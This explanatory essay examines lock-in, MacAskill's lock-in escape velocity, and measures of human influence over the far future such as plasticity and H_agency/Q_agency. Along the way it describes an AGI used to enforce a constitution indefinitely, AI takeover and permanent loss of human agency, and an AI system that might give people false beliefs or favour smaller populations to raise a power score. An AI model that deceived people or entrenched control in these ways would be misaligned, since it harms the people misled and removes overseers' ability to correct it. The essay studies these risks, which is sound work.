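A common objection to trying to improve the long-run future is that, apart from preventing extinction, the effects of anything we do will eventually "wash out". In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill replies that some effects could meet three conditions:

- They could easily have failed to happen.
- They last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime.
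- They predictably change the expected value of the future.

The third condition excludes the passer-by's effects on the weather.

The essay adopts a definition of *lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. This is close to a fall in entropy. A locked-in feature can still vary over time, since a society could lock in a cycle of booms and busts. Lock-in can also happen without anyone having influence over the result, for example if an accident permanently settled which of two countries dominated the world.

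MacAskill's main example involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. A dominant power could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the AGI in several places, and periodically reload the original to check whether its successors still had the same goals. Leaders who became immortal could keep power themselves. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, their first allocation during space settlement could also last indefinitely.

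Past institutions have rarely lasted, but that does not fully answer this argument. Past rulers died and could not reliably determine what their successors would want, and unexpected inventions and foreign rivals often upset their plans. MacAskill argues that new technology could remove all these obstacles. But someone would still have to use each technology successfully, and a perfect copy of an AGI's goals would include any mistake in the original.

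Temporary power could be enough to begin securing lasting power. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its position for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If each stage has a 10% chance of failure, the government has a 48% chance of surviving the seven stages needed to reach 1,270 years. If the chance of failure is instead 10% every 10 years, its chance of lasting that long is about one in 650,000. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people in power can use it to reduce their risk of losing it over time.

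MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, and there is no record of comparable events to test it against. It also concerns how much the events of this century will settle, not how much influence any group has over those events.

### How much people have steered so far

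Even if humans have been the only advanced decision-makers on Earth, they may have had little control over its long-run course. The people of the 1870s did not choose a world with nuclear weapons, social media and climate change for their great-great-grandchildren. Those things resulted from human actions, but also from competition, unexpected discoveries and unplanned combinations of decisions.

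Some writers on the long-run future use the term *choice transition* for a possible shift after which deliberate choices would determine which large forces shape the world. This would require some agent or coalition to have preferences about the long run, understand how its actions affect it, and coordinate well enough to act on that understanding. The agent or coalition would not need to control everything, and many people with different aims could share in the decisions. Humanity meets each of these conditions to some degree today, but probably not well enough to choose its overall direction.

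On this view, people's share of the influence over the distant future could be small even without any AI. A measure that divides influence only between humans and AI would hide this, because it would give people 100% of the total before AI existed, however little of the outcome they determined. It could later show people's share falling while AI forecasts and negotiation tools were helping them steer for the first time. It could also miss influence lost to forces that nobody controls, such as competition that pushes companies or AI systems towards results none of them would choose.

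One could reply that past people changed the long-run future enormously. Early hunters, for instance, helped drive many large animals to extinction, and nobody has reversed this. A causal measure would assign these hunters considerable exercised influence, but a measure of what they could deliberately bring about would assign them much less, because they had little way of knowing what would follow. How much people have steered history therefore depends on how long the effects lasted and whether unintended effects count.

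Exercised influence can also be impossible to measure until much later. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have shaped the very distant future if AGI-based institutions preserve some of their liberal values. Without those institutions, the effects of the same actions would probably fade.

### People who do not yet exist

Most of the people who will affect the world in the year 3000 have not been born yet. Their decisions look like the random flips of the switch if a measure treats them as part of the environment, but are evidence of their influence if it treats them as agents. Earlier people's influence fades partly because later people are free to change what they inherit.

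Suppose 100 people take turns controlling the switch for one step each. If it stays unlocked, each person has 0.92 bits of influence over its position at the end of their turn. If the first person locks it, that person has 1 bit of influence at every horizon and the other 99 have none. A measure that counts only lasting effects would give the highest score to the person who left everyone else without a choice, and a score near zero to an early person who deliberately kept the switch unlocked. An assessment of long-run influence should also count the options that people leave to those who come after them.

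It is also unclear who should count. MacAskill expects that the vast majority of beings created after AGI would be AI systems with preferences chosen by their designers. Treating a digital copy of a person as human could then raise the human share from almost nothing to almost everything.

Heitzig and Potham expect very large applications of their measure to raise questions about population ethics and who counts as human. Since their formula for aggregate human power gives lower scores to larger populations, it could give an AI system a reason to prefer a future with fewer people. The axioms behind the formula mainly concern how power is distributed among people, so they provide little reason to trust its comparisons between populations of different sizes.

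### Changing what later people want

Someone can also influence the future by shaping the people who will make later decisions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* measures part of this effect with *plasticity*, the amount of information that an agent's observations carry into its actions. If two agents interact only with each other, one agent's plasticity equals the other's empowerment. In the paper's example of two poker players, the more Alice's actions can affect what Bob does, the more plastic Bob is.

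Plasticity measures changes in behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish between giving people better information and making them want something else. Suppose a designer chooses whether a successor will want a switch on or off. The successor has complete control of the switch and sets it as the designer intended 99% of the time. The designer's choice then gives them 0.92 bits of influence over the switch. The successor has 1 bit, because they could still choose either position. Their scores add up to 1.92 bits, although a switch with two positions can hold only 1 bit.

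Both scores correctly measure potential influence, but they describe different abilities. Intervening on the designer's choice would nearly always change the position of the switch, which shows how much the designer contributed. We would miss this if we looked only at what the successor could do. The successor also gets what they want, so a satisfaction survey would reveal no problem.

MacAskill argues that a dictatorship after AGI might not need to watch its citizens, because whoever designed the citizens could ensure that they supported it. People could also change themselves. For example, someone could choose to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey, so they would be unlikely to undo the change. Even without a dictator, less extreme control over the values of children or AI systems could entrench the moral views of the time.

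Measures based on many possible goals reduce this problem, since merely being content doesn't give someone a high score. But someone who could reach many goals can still score highly even if they will never want most of them. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that their AI system might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another, if this helped them coordinate and increased their measured power. Parents and teachers shape what people want too, so anyone worried about manipulation needs a way to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence, and measuring influence in bits cannot distinguish the two.

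### Agency as a number from 0 to 1

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026 by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, represents the influence people have at time *t* with a single number, H_agency(*t*). It is 0 if people have no meaningful agency and 1 if they have strong, effective influence. Influence here means the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. People can have this influence without supervising every action.

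The Sienickis offer this number only as "conceptual shorthand". The scale isn't calibrated, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 doesn't mean that people have lost half their influence. The number also doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest.

H_agency measures people's current level of agency, separately from the chance of losing it permanently. Q_agency is the probability that they avoid permanent loss, given some specified hazardous process involving AI. For example, if people temporarily delegate many decisions to AI systems but keep a reliable way to take those decisions back, H_agency is low and Q_agency is high. If people still make nearly all important decisions but are about to adopt a system that they could never remove, H_agency is high and Q_agency is low.

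The distinction also applies to the switch. Someone who has lost control of it may get it back tomorrow if it stays unlocked, and whoever controls it today may be about to lose it forever. Even a very low Q_agency would not show that people had already lost their influence permanently. That would require evidence that they had no realistic way to regain it, and a long period without recovery would not be enough.
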